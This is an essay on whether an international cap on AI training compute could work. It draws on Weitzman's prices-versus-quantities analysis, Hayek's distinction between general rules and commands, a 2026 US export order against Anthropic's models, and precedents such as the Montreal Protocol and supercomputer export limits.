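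Even a perfect measurement of past algorithmic progress might mislead an authority, because the cap would change the rate of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the apparently steady progress comes from scaling up a few good ideas, it would slow when scaling stopped, and the cap would stay effective for longer. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to real training runs means extrapolating by a factor of at least 100,000.

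Other factors favor continued progress under a cap. Epoch AI attributes a large part of the efficiency gains to better training data, which a compute cap doesn't restrict. Any threshold also gives people an incentive to find ways to use less compute, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues. A hard cap would create a much stronger incentive than a reporting rule does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI may take over much of the research on efficiency and speed it up. Nobody can say which effects would be stronger, because knowledge of the rate of progress under a cap won't exist until somebody imposes one.

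Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in computing. If chips kept improving at that rate and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, achieving the same capability would cost about $800,000 after three years. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, it would cost about $21,000, which a great many people could afford, and inspectors would not think to check them.

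### What a training cap doesn't count

A cap on training compute does not limit the compute people use to run a model once they have it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If each agent had kept one H100 chip fully busy, together they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft treaty's ceiling for training. The real figure may be quite different, because one chip can serve many agents.

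Running models is also getting more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that this efficiency improves around threefold a year. So the same stock of chips can run more agents, or let each one think for longer.

Developers can also get around the limit through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model picks up much of the larger one's ability without repeating its training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take just under 10²⁴, which the draft treaty's cap would allow. Large models may not distil as well. But models well above 10²⁴ already exist, so under a cap adopted now, developers would still have plenty of large models to distil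 unless governments also controlled access to them. New York's legislators tried to address distilled models by naming them in an early version of the RAISE Act, but later removed the reference. CSIS notes that naming one technique would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and their makers can't take them back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning one, or training it a little further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Freethink's *Governing AGI* describes a narrowing American lead and cites an estimate by Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, that Chinese models trailed by three months in March 2025. The best open models are still some months behind at the end of 2026.

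A short lag matters because an authority has roughly that long to act after seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model, which its owner can withdraw, before the same ability appears in a model that nobody can withdraw. A cap would shorten the lag further by stopping the leading developers from advancing while others caught up. That may be acceptable if every model below the cap is safe, but if the cap is too high, many people will end up with dangerous models.

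A familiar complaint about thresholds hardly matters compared with these. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will stay just below 10²⁶ to avoid the law's duties, but an authority that sets a cap wants developers to stay below it.

### What a cap gives up

An authority would know least about the value of the models that a cap would prevent. Developers' spending gives a rough lower bound, since a company that pays $70 million for a training run presumably expects to earn at least that much. But the company's estimate leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay and what other people learn from the result. Nobody choosing a cap in 2023 could have listed the Navier–Stokes solution among the expected benefits, let alone estimated its value.

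A technical limit can also cause harm where regulators don't expect it. In the 1990s the United States limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys, hoping to keep strong cryptography out of foreign hands. Freethink recounts that companies didn't want to maintain two versions of their products, so the weak standard became the default and made Americans less secure too.

### A cap or a price?

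Ignorance about costs doesn't by itself rule out a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed why in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which compares two ways of restraining an activity. An authority can fix the quantity, as a cap does, or it can charge a price, such as a tax on each operation, and let people decide how much to do. If it knew everything, it could get the same result either way. Weitzman supposed that it must choose before it knows what restraint will cost. On average, the price then does better than the quantity limit by

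s²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

B is the benefit of restraint, meaning the danger it prevents, and C is the cost of restraint to developers and users.

- C″ is how much more each further unit of restraint costs than the one before it.
- B″ is how the benefit changes from one unit of restraint to the next. It is usually negative, because the earliest restraint prevents the worst danger.
- s² is the variance of the authority's error about the cost of one more unit, meaning the average of the squared error.

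A positive result favours the price, such as a tax, and a negative one favours the cap. Suppose C″ = 1 and restraint costs developers 1 more per unit than the authority expected. Under a cap, they still hold back as much as planned. Under a tax, they hold back one unit less, which saves them 0.5 more than the extra tax they pay. The effect on everyone else depends on B″.

If B″ is −0.5, danger grows only gently as restraint decreases. The lost protection is worth 0.25 more than the tax, but society still comes out 0.25 ahead. The formula gives +0.25s², which is positive for errors of any size, so a price is better. If B″ is −4, the lost protection is worth 2 more than the tax, and society is 1.5 worse off. The formula then gives −1.5s², so a cap is better.

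This is the best answer economics has to the knowledge objection. If AI is harmless up to 10²⁵ operations and disastrous just beyond, B″ is hugely negative near that point, and a tax set slightly too low would let somebody cross the line. A cap prevents the crossing however badly the authority has misjudged what developers and their customers would lose. Because s² multiplies the whole expression, the cap's advantage grows with the authority's uncertainty about those losses. Errors about the danger drop out of the formula, provided they are unrelated to errors about cost, because neither a cap nor a tax adjusts to them.

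All this depends on the authority knowing roughly where the sharp rise is. If it believes in a disaster threshold but thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the four tenfold intervals between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, each tenfold increase in compute within that range adds a quarter of the disaster to the expected loss. The threshold is as abrupt as before, but the expected loss rises steadily, so B″ is zero when restraint is measured in factors of ten. With C″ still at 1, the formula gives +0.5s², and the price is better again.

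A range that wide is plausible. If an authority knew today's threshold exactly and then relied on Epoch AI's interval of two- to fiftyfold a year, its estimate of the threshold after three years would span a factor of more than 15,000. Frequent measurement would narrow this range, at least for abilities that someone can test.

The formula's support for a price is limited too. It is an approximation that works best for smooth curves and modest errors, and a disaster would involve neither. It also depends on people responding to prices, but a government seeking a military advantage might pay almost any tax.

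A frightened authority could instead set the cap at 10²⁴, the bottom of the range, because it feels sure that no disaster threshold lies below that point. Expected danger starts to rise just above it, so a firm cap makes sense there. But the cap would rule out every model between 10²⁴ and the true threshold, which might be ten thousand times higher. The safe point would also fall as algorithms improve, at a rate the authority doesn't know.

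## Is a compute cap a general rule or a discretionary command?

If a cap has to fall as algorithms improve, somebody must have the power to lower it. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that since every state acts, it matters less how much a state does than whether people can foresee how its officials will use their powers and plan around it. The Highway Code is a general rule because it applies to all drivers and lets them choose where to go. An official who orders a driver to take a particular road is issuing a discretionary command.

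### What a general rule needs

Hayek kept working on the distinction until the 1970s. A general rule in his sense has four features:

- It covers a type of act, in an unknown number of future cases, without picking out particular people.
- People know it before they act.
- It binds everyone alike, including the government.
- It nearly always forbids something, and leaves people free to do anything else.

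A legislator can easily fake the first of these. Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, imagined a law that applies only to people whose fingerprints fit a certain formula. The law names nobody, but it applies to only one person.

General rules require less knowledge than commands because they leave the detailed decisions to people who know the circumstances. An official who decides how many pigs farmers will raise, or which coal mines will operate, has to weigh one group's needs against another's, and again whenever conditions change. Whoever writes a traffic code doesn't need to know where anybody is going. Hayek counted this ignorance as an advantage, because legislators who can't foresee whom a rule will help can't use it to favour their friends.

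The International Center for Law & Economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively, partly because no regulator knows what AI should become. An official would need that knowledge to direct AI research, but not to forbid one kind of training run.

A traffic rule is easier to choose than a compute cap, though. As Hayek pointed out, it doesn't matter whether everyone drives on the left or the right, so long as they all do the same. But the choice between a cap of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations matters a great deal, so the authority still has to know enough to make it.

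### The prohibitions Hayek accepted

Hayek thought building regulations and factory laws might be wise or foolish, but he had no objection in principle if legislators meant them to be permanent and did not use them to help or harm particular people. He later accepted food hygiene laws and restrictions on the sale of explosives, poisons, weapons and drugs. He even accepted some licensing, provided that anyone who met the published standards had a legal right to the licence, so that officials couldn't use it to control how many people entered a trade.

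In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek considered whether to ban phosphorus matches, which poisoned the workers who made them. He wrote that no general principle could settle the question and that a government had to weigh the costs of a ban against the gain. He added a presumption against such bans, because people nearly always underestimate the costs and can never fully count the new developments that a ban prevents. A compute cap could therefore be legitimate by his standards and still be a mistake.

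### An international authority that can say no

Hayek is known as an opponent of central power, but in *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939, reprinted by FEE in 2017) he argued for a federation of states, mainly to prevent war. With goods, people and money moving freely between them, the member states could no longer prop up the prices of their own industries. The federation couldn't easily do it for them, because its peoples would not agree on whom to help. Hayek doubted that a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to support the British chemical industry. So neither level would have certain powers that national governments then used. The federation could stop its members from interfering with trade, but it could not intervene in their place.

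In the last chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek asked for an international authority strong enough to restrain countries from harming their neighbours but unable to direct how they use their resources. The authority would itself have to obey fixed rules. He repeated the idea in 1979, complaining that governments had instead created many specialised international bodies, each pursuing its own regulations.

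A treaty that only forbids dangerous training runs has the form Hayek wanted. If a model trained in one country could devastate others, the treaty would also serve his purpose of stopping countries from harming their neighbours. Anyone who cites him against every kind of world authority over AI overlooks his support for one that prevents such harm.

However, the authority Hayek proposed was mostly meant to restrain governments, and so leave private people freer, while a compute cap would restrain private people too. To enforce it, governments would have to keep track of chips and let inspectors into data centres, so the treaty would have to impose duties as well as prohibitions. Hayek also wanted to begin with a few similar countries. He believed the League of Nations had been weak because its founders tried to include the whole world, and he warned that measures capable of making war impossible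 might be worse than war.

Hayek's 1939 essay also contains a difficulty for his own scheme. He observed that American states got round the ban on tariffs between them by using sanitary rules, inspections and fees. He concluded that no list of specific prohibitions would be enough and that a federation would probably need general powers of restraint. Developers can get round a compute cap in a similar way, for example by distilling an existing model. But an authority with a general power to stop evasion has to judge what counts as evasion, which gives it back some of the discretion Hayek wanted to remove.

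### Four limits compared

The table compares four possible limits on AI with Hayek's criteria.

| Limit | Covers a type of act? | Known in advance? | Equal for all? | Only forbids? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat compute cap | Yes | Yes | On paper | Yes |
| Capability trigger | No, a result | Partly | If everyone takes the same tests | Yes |
| Licence for each project | Only if the conditions are general | Only if the conditions are precise | Depends on the officials | No, developers need permission |
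| Cap that a body can move at will | Yes | Until the next change | On paper | Yes |

The flat cap does best, but it can still affect developers unequally. Public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, so legislators who set a cap there would know quite well whom they were restraining, which is uncomfortably close to the fingerprint law. A cap of 10²⁴ would cover many more developers, but if it applied only to new training, companies that already own larger models would keep an advantage that no newcomer could lawfully match. Hayek accepted predictable effects on particular people as long as they were not the reason for the law.

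A capability trigger forbids a result, and Hayek wrote, about monopolies, that the law can effectively prohibit only kinds of action, not states of affairs. Developers would face a version of this problem because they know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but learn much of what the model can do only afterwards. Pachocki's measure, perplexity, would reduce the problem, because a developer can track it during training and stop. A trigger based on "dangerous capabilities" would be much less predictable. Hayek thought that legislators who write words like "fair" and "reasonable" into statutes hand power to whoever interprets them, and "dangerous" has the same effect.

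A licence could pass most of Hayek's tests if every developer who met published conditions had a right to one and could challenge a refusal in court. But nobody can directly measure a risk like the AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe. If the assessors said 2%, a developer who believed the figure was 0.5% would have little evidence to show a judge. Hayek also claimed that officials with discretion over monopolies soon start to distinguish good ones from bad, and then spend more effort protecting the good ones than preventing the bad. An AI licensing body might similarly come to protect the laboratories it knows and trusts.

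A cap that can be changed is harder to classify. If the body changes the cap for everyone and gives plenty of notice, it is making a new general rule. If it halves the cap a week before the only company near the limit begins a training run, it is in effect giving that company an order.

### The orders of June 2026

The American government's actions in June 2026 are an example of discretion over AI models in practice. President Trump had just signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which, according to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created without a statute.

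On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Lawfare reports that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. It also reports that Anthropic's systems couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so the company withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans.

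Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. His letter lifted the licence requirement for specific listed organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Lawfare later published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which concludes that the government is in effect licensing models.

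The order of 12 June meets the last of Hayek's criteria, because it forbade something, but it fails the others. It applied to one company, under no published standard, and the first exemptions went to organisations on a list. A treaty that "only forbids" could work the same way if its officials can choose whom to forbid. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

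Publishing the standard would have helped, but according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and still declined to make it public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, so it doesn't treat all developers equally either.

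The order had a reasonable defence. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, sets out the case that export law has always covered software and is meant for things like a model with both civilian and military uses. A compute cap wouldn't have helped, since a jailbreak discovered after release has nothing to do with how many operations went into training. Officials who could only apply rules written in advance might have had to leave a dangerous model online.

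Hayek accepted temporary emergency powers if the body that granted them could revoke them at any time, and he wanted full compensation for people whom the authorities wrongly coerced on suspicion of a crime. A treaty could give its officials emergency powers on the same two conditions, which would let them act fast but require compensation for their mistakes.

The episode is also awkward for critics who would rather have no AI law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power. The events of June make that fear look reasonable, but officials used a power Congress had given them over exports, not a choke point built for AI. A published rule limiting what officials could do might have protected Anthropic better than having no rule did.

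### A fixed rule or a revisable one?

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of deciding in advance and deciding later. A rule might forbid driving above 55 miles an hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. The rule takes more work to write because legislators have to investigate suitable speeds first, but the standard takes more work to use because drivers have to guess what it means and courts have to work it out. Kaplow concludes that rules make most sense for things people do often, since legislators investigate once and everybody benefits each time the rule applies.

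Suppose a rule costs F more than a standard to write and saves s in each case. If it covers n cases before somebody has to rewrite it, the rule is cheaper when

n × s > F.

If F is $50 million and s is $1 million, the rule has to cover more than 50 models to pay for itself. A rule at 10²⁶ would fall far short with the three models known in May. A rule at 10²⁵ could cover enough if it lasted until the end of 2028, when Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above that threshold. But if the authority had to repeat the whole investigation every year, only one year's models would count towards the 50.

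These are only the costs of making and applying law, and the harm from a catastrophe would be far greater. A court ruling afterwards that a training run had been too dangerous would also come too late. For the worst risks, the practical alternative to a rule is a licence, which requires officials to judge each project before it starts.

Kaplow also separates the question of whether a law is a rule from the question of whether it is simple. A rule can be complicated, so a cap could come with a published timetable for lowering it. Suppose the cap starts at K and falls by a factor of d each year, while algorithms become g times as efficient. After t years, developers could lawfully train models as able as those that take

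K × (g/d)ᵗ

operations today. With K at 10²⁴ and d at 3, the cap stays equally strict if g is also 3. If g turns out to be 10, the cap is 37 times looser than intended after three years, and if g is only 2, it is more than three times too strict. The timetable meets all of Hayek's tests, and it could still fail to prevent the danger.

The authority could instead lower the cap according to measured progress. That would reduce the error, but the estimates differ so widely that whoever chose the method would largely choose the cap. This is still a narrower power than licensing, because it's hard to aim a worldwide estimate of efficiency at one company. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes giving regulators much more freedom, including the power to update their criteria as the technology changes. That power suits a threshold for inspections, but with a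 cap it would let regulators decide which models may exist.

Making rules hard to revise doesn't necessarily constrain officials. Dickinson describes how American agencies that face elaborate procedures for changing their rules have increasingly turned to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which the public can't easily scrutinise. If a treaty's compute cap became obsolete and its members couldn't agree on a new one, the strongest governments might put private pressure on developers instead.

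Hayek's solution was to separate the powers, so that agencies which act on particular cases work under rules they cannot alter. For a compute cap, this means the inspectors who decide whether a company has broken the limit should not also set it. The body that sets the limit could change it only for everyone at once and only after notice. Notice lets people plan, but if developers learn in January that the cap will be lowered the following January, they have a year to finish the training runs it will forbid.

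## Have international technology agreements changed their rules as knowledge grew?

Governments have changed the rules of the 1987 Montreal Protocol in roughly this way for nearly forty years. The treaty restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Members change the limits together, after months of notice. The cuts required in 1987 were modest, but members have tightened the treaty many times since, so a global rule need not preserve what its authors believed when they signed it. Other agreements on technology have adapted slowly or not at all, and one set of limits changed constantly for reasons that had little to do with the danger.

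### The Montreal Protocol

In the early 1970s, scientists began to warn that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the ozone layer. A first treaty in 1985 required only research and data sharing. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs to 50% of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could increase their use for some years before their own limits began.

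Nobody had shown that half was the right amount. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica was only two years old, and scientists had not yet settled its cause. The Montreal Protocol therefore includes a procedure, called adjustment, for changing the numbers:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
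2. Anyone who wants to change a limit on the strength of those assessments must give the other members at least six months' notice before the meeting.
3. The members try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. No parliament has to ratify it.

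Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol's list requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed on the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted the latest amendment in 2016, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows that 25 of the 198 members had not ratified it nearly ten years later.

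At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of all consumption, which gave the largest users something close to a veto. The Ozone Secretariat records that members dropped that condition in 1990 and required majorities among both developing and developed countries. Members have never held a vote, but the voting rule may still matter, since a country has less reason to hold out if it knows the others can overrule it.

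| Year | Main changes (dates are for developed countries) |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFCs, freeze halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
| 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000, add other chemicals, create a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, add HCFCs (milder replacements for CFCs) |
| 1995 | Lower the ceiling on HCFCs |
| 1997 | Require licences for imports and exports |
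| 1999 | Add another chemical, extend the controls on HCFCs |
| 2007 | Bring forward the end of HCFCs |
| 2016 | Add HFCs, which had replaced HCFCs |

Some of these changes were small. In 1995, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a figure in the formula that capped HCFCs from 3.1 to 2.8. The 2016 change, made in Kigali, dealt with a problem the treaty had helped to create. Industry had adopted HFCs because members were phasing out HCFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

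Officials did not have to know the best replacement for CFCs in every use. Electronics firms, for instance, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent. The limit forced people who knew the circuit boards to look for alternatives, and many firms found ways to skip the cleaning. Engineers from industry also sat on the technical panels, so some of their knowledge reached the people choosing the limits. Some chemical firms stood to profit from the replacements, which made agreement easier.

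A country could ask for an exemption if nobody had found a replacement in time. In 1992 members agreed that a use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and no acceptable alternative existed. Asthma inhalers were the main case. A government had to name the quantity it wanted, the technical panel reviewed the request, and members approved an amount for a limited period. Hayek distrusted this kind of discretionary procedure, but it governed small quantities, and the requests dwindled as manufacturers redesigned their inhalers.

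The Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The chemicals last for decades in the air, so the atmosphere responds slowly. Over Antarctica, their levels have fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 expert assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

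A single year's ozone hole is poor evidence either way. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because unusual winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026), WMO's American counterpart, quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

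The treaty has also left known gaps open. It doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products. Experts used to assume that only 0.5% of these chemicals leaked, but *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (Reimann et al., 2026) puts the figure at 3.6%. It estimates that the leakage, if it continues, could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years. The treaty's members discussed these chemicals in November 2025 and postponed a decision. The treaty doesn't control nitrous oxide either, though it also destroys ozone. Lesotho asked for a new assessment of the gas in July 2026 and then withdrew the request. Much nitrous oxide comes from fertilised fields, and farmers have no replacement for fertiliser as convenient as the replacements for CFCs.

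Even the supply of knowledge is insecure. Members' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, don't match measurements of the air. These measurements are a valuable check because they don't rely on the honesty of the people the treaty restrains. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, and in November members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

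### Export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute cap is a limit on the speed of computers that firms could sell abroad. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, a committee to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and each member could block another's exports. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Under its voluntary successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides what to sell.

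*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the computer speeds above which the United States required an export licence. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figures below from 1995 onward are for sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) | Who pressed for it, and why |
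|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department's starting point |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The US government, citing faster machines and new uses |
| 1995 (in force 1996) | 7,000 | President Clinton, relying on a study his administration had commissioned |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Clinton, citing computers on sale elsewhere |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton, who by then wanted to end the controls |
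| 2002 | 190,000 | President Bush, expecting faster servers |
| 2005 | New unit | Wassenaar's members, reportedly with help from US officials and industry |

The threshold rose on seven occasions in ten years, and the total increase was almost exactly what doubling every year would have produced. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop could perform between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit. Computer makers pressed for increases throughout, arguing that foreign rivals would otherwise take their customers. Japan resisted at least once, in 1993, when the United States loosened the controls on its own. The Japanese government protested and accepted only part of the change. Wassenaar's threshold stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2002, when members raised it to 190,000, the level the United States had already adopted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance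 Computer Update* (2003) describes the change.

These rules did change, but the revisions followed the market much more closely than knowledge of the danger. Since 1998 the law had required the president to justify each increase by reporting on the availability of foreign machines, their military uses and the effect on national security. Congress's audit office, the GAO, repeatedly found that the last two received too little attention. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study behind the increase to 7,000 for not assessing what countries of concern could do with the computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the jump to 190,000. The White House had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available, but IT World Canada reports that only one of ten companies the auditors surveyed had such a machine.

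Considering what was available on the market made some sense. If a buyer in Beijing can get an equally fast computer from someone else, refusing to sell protects nobody, whatever the computer can do. But that argument only works if another seller exists, and the law never defined "widely available".

MTOPS also worked less well as a measure once supercomputers no longer had to be single large machines. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many small computers that each fell below the threshold, and a congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing so. Within a few months in 2000 and 2001, the audit office, the Defense Science Board and CSIS all recommended abandoning MTOPS. Clinton also wanted Congress to repeal the legal requirements behind the controls, but Congress kept them, and in 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

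Wassenaar's members replaced their unit of computer performance only in December 2005. The new unit counts calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which suited the scientific computing of the time. Developers now train AI models mostly with shorter numbers, so this unit would miss most of the calculations used in training.

Technology and commercial pressure both pushed the export thresholds up, and officials mostly gave way. A compute cap that has to come down as algorithms improve would face the same two pressures.

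### Weapons, oceans and drugs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. Members can change the lists without ratification. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. After an objection, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Members first used this procedure to extend the lists in November 2019, adding the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned several people in England the year before. Russia and a group of Western countries each proposed additions, and the conference accepted both sets.

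The lists had fallen well behind public knowledge, because a former Soviet chemist had published the structures of such agents in 2008. But the delay did less harm than it might have, since the Convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. A compute cap counts only operations and has no similar ban, so it would allow a small model even if that model turned out to be dangerous.

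The London Protocol, which governs dumping at sea, shows how much the amendment procedure affects whether new rules take effect. In 2006 its members amended an annex to allow companies to store carbon dioxide under the seabed. Annex amendments apply after 100 days to every member that doesn't opt out, and this one was in force by February 2007. In 2013 the members adopted rules on ocean geoengineering, such as scattering iron to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. These rules amend the main text, so two-thirds of the members have to ratify them. Only a handful have done so, and the rules have never entered into force.

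The UN drug conventions adapted slowly despite an easy voting rule. In 1961 governments placed cannabis in the strictest category, for especially harmful drugs with little medical value. A simple majority of a UN commission can move a drug out of that category if the World Health Organization recommends it. But the organisation's expert committee did not fully review cannabis until 2018, when doctors in many countries were already prescribing it or medicines made from it. The commission approved the move in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. Cannabis is still in another restrictive category, and Canada and Uruguay have legalised recreational sales in defiance of the convention.

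Governments discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, for 13 years before agreeing to start developing international rules on them. An expert group had adopted guiding principles in 2019 and had been drafting possible elements of an agreement since 2024. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the experts now have two years to draft the rules. Governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could delay the rest while the technology changed enormously.

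### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Measurable limit? | Harmless substitutes? | Expert panel? | Change without unanimity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Usually | Yes, on a timetable | Yes | Tightened repeatedly |
| Computer export limits | Yes, but the unit aged | No | No | The US could act alone | Raised seven times in ten years |
| Chemical weapons lists | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes | Yes | First extended after 22 years |
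| Ocean geoengineering | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but members must ratify | Not in force |
| Drug conventions (cannabis) | Yes | For some patients | Yes, without a timetable | Yes | Partly loosened after 59 years |
| Autonomous weapons | No agreed definition | Disputed | No | No | 13 years of talks before a decision to develop rules |

Six well-known cases can't prove which feature matters most, especially since the Montreal Protocol has every feature. But they do show that some features aren't enough alone, including a number that anyone could check (as in the computer limits) and majority voting (as in the drug conventions).

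Substitutes made limits on CFCs easier to accept but made limits on supercomputers useless. A good CFC replacement keeps food cold without damaging the ozone layer, while a cluster of small computers did the same work as the supercomputer its owner wasn't allowed to buy, including any weapons research. Distilled models and more efficient algorithms could undermine a compute cap in the same way.

The role of the expert panels fits the idea of planned adaptation. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen use this term for programmes that revise their rules when knowledge improves and also work to produce that knowledge. They found it rare in American regulation of health, safety and the environment. One example is the limit on fine particles in the air, since the Environmental Protection Agency must review it every five years and also funds relevant research.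 The Montreal Protocol meets both conditions. The computer controls met only the first, since officials revised them constantly but made little effort to find out what the machines could do in the wrong hands.

But panels can only advise. In 2026 the Protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion over three years. Members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier funding. Donors complained that past estimates had been too high, and the unspent money gives that complaint some support.

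Another approach is for several jurisdictions to do the learning instead of one authority. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions share a broad goal but don't know the best way to reach it. Each chooses its own methods, all monitor the results, and they copy what works where conditions are similar. Over time their rules may converge or stay different. Crum argues that this theory fits the EU's AI Act better than the usual account, in which Europe sets the standard for the world, because the Act leaves so much open.

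Experimentalist governance would preserve much of what economists who raise the knowledge objection value, since it keeps many trials going at once. The Montreal Protocol allows some of this experimentation, because it limits ozone-depleting substances but lets each country decide whether to meet the limits through taxes, permits or bans. A compute cap would allow similar variety in enforcement, but it would forbid any country from trying a higher cap and reporting what happened.

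### Do limits ever loosen?

If the knowledge objection is right, officials will tighten a rule when a danger looks worse but fail to loosen it when the danger is smaller than they thought, because the rule forbids the trials that would show this. The Montreal Protocol is a weak test of this prediction, since the early news about the ozone layer was mostly bad. The 1987 text let members cancel the cut to 50% by a two-thirds vote, but they soon learned that they needed to cut much further.

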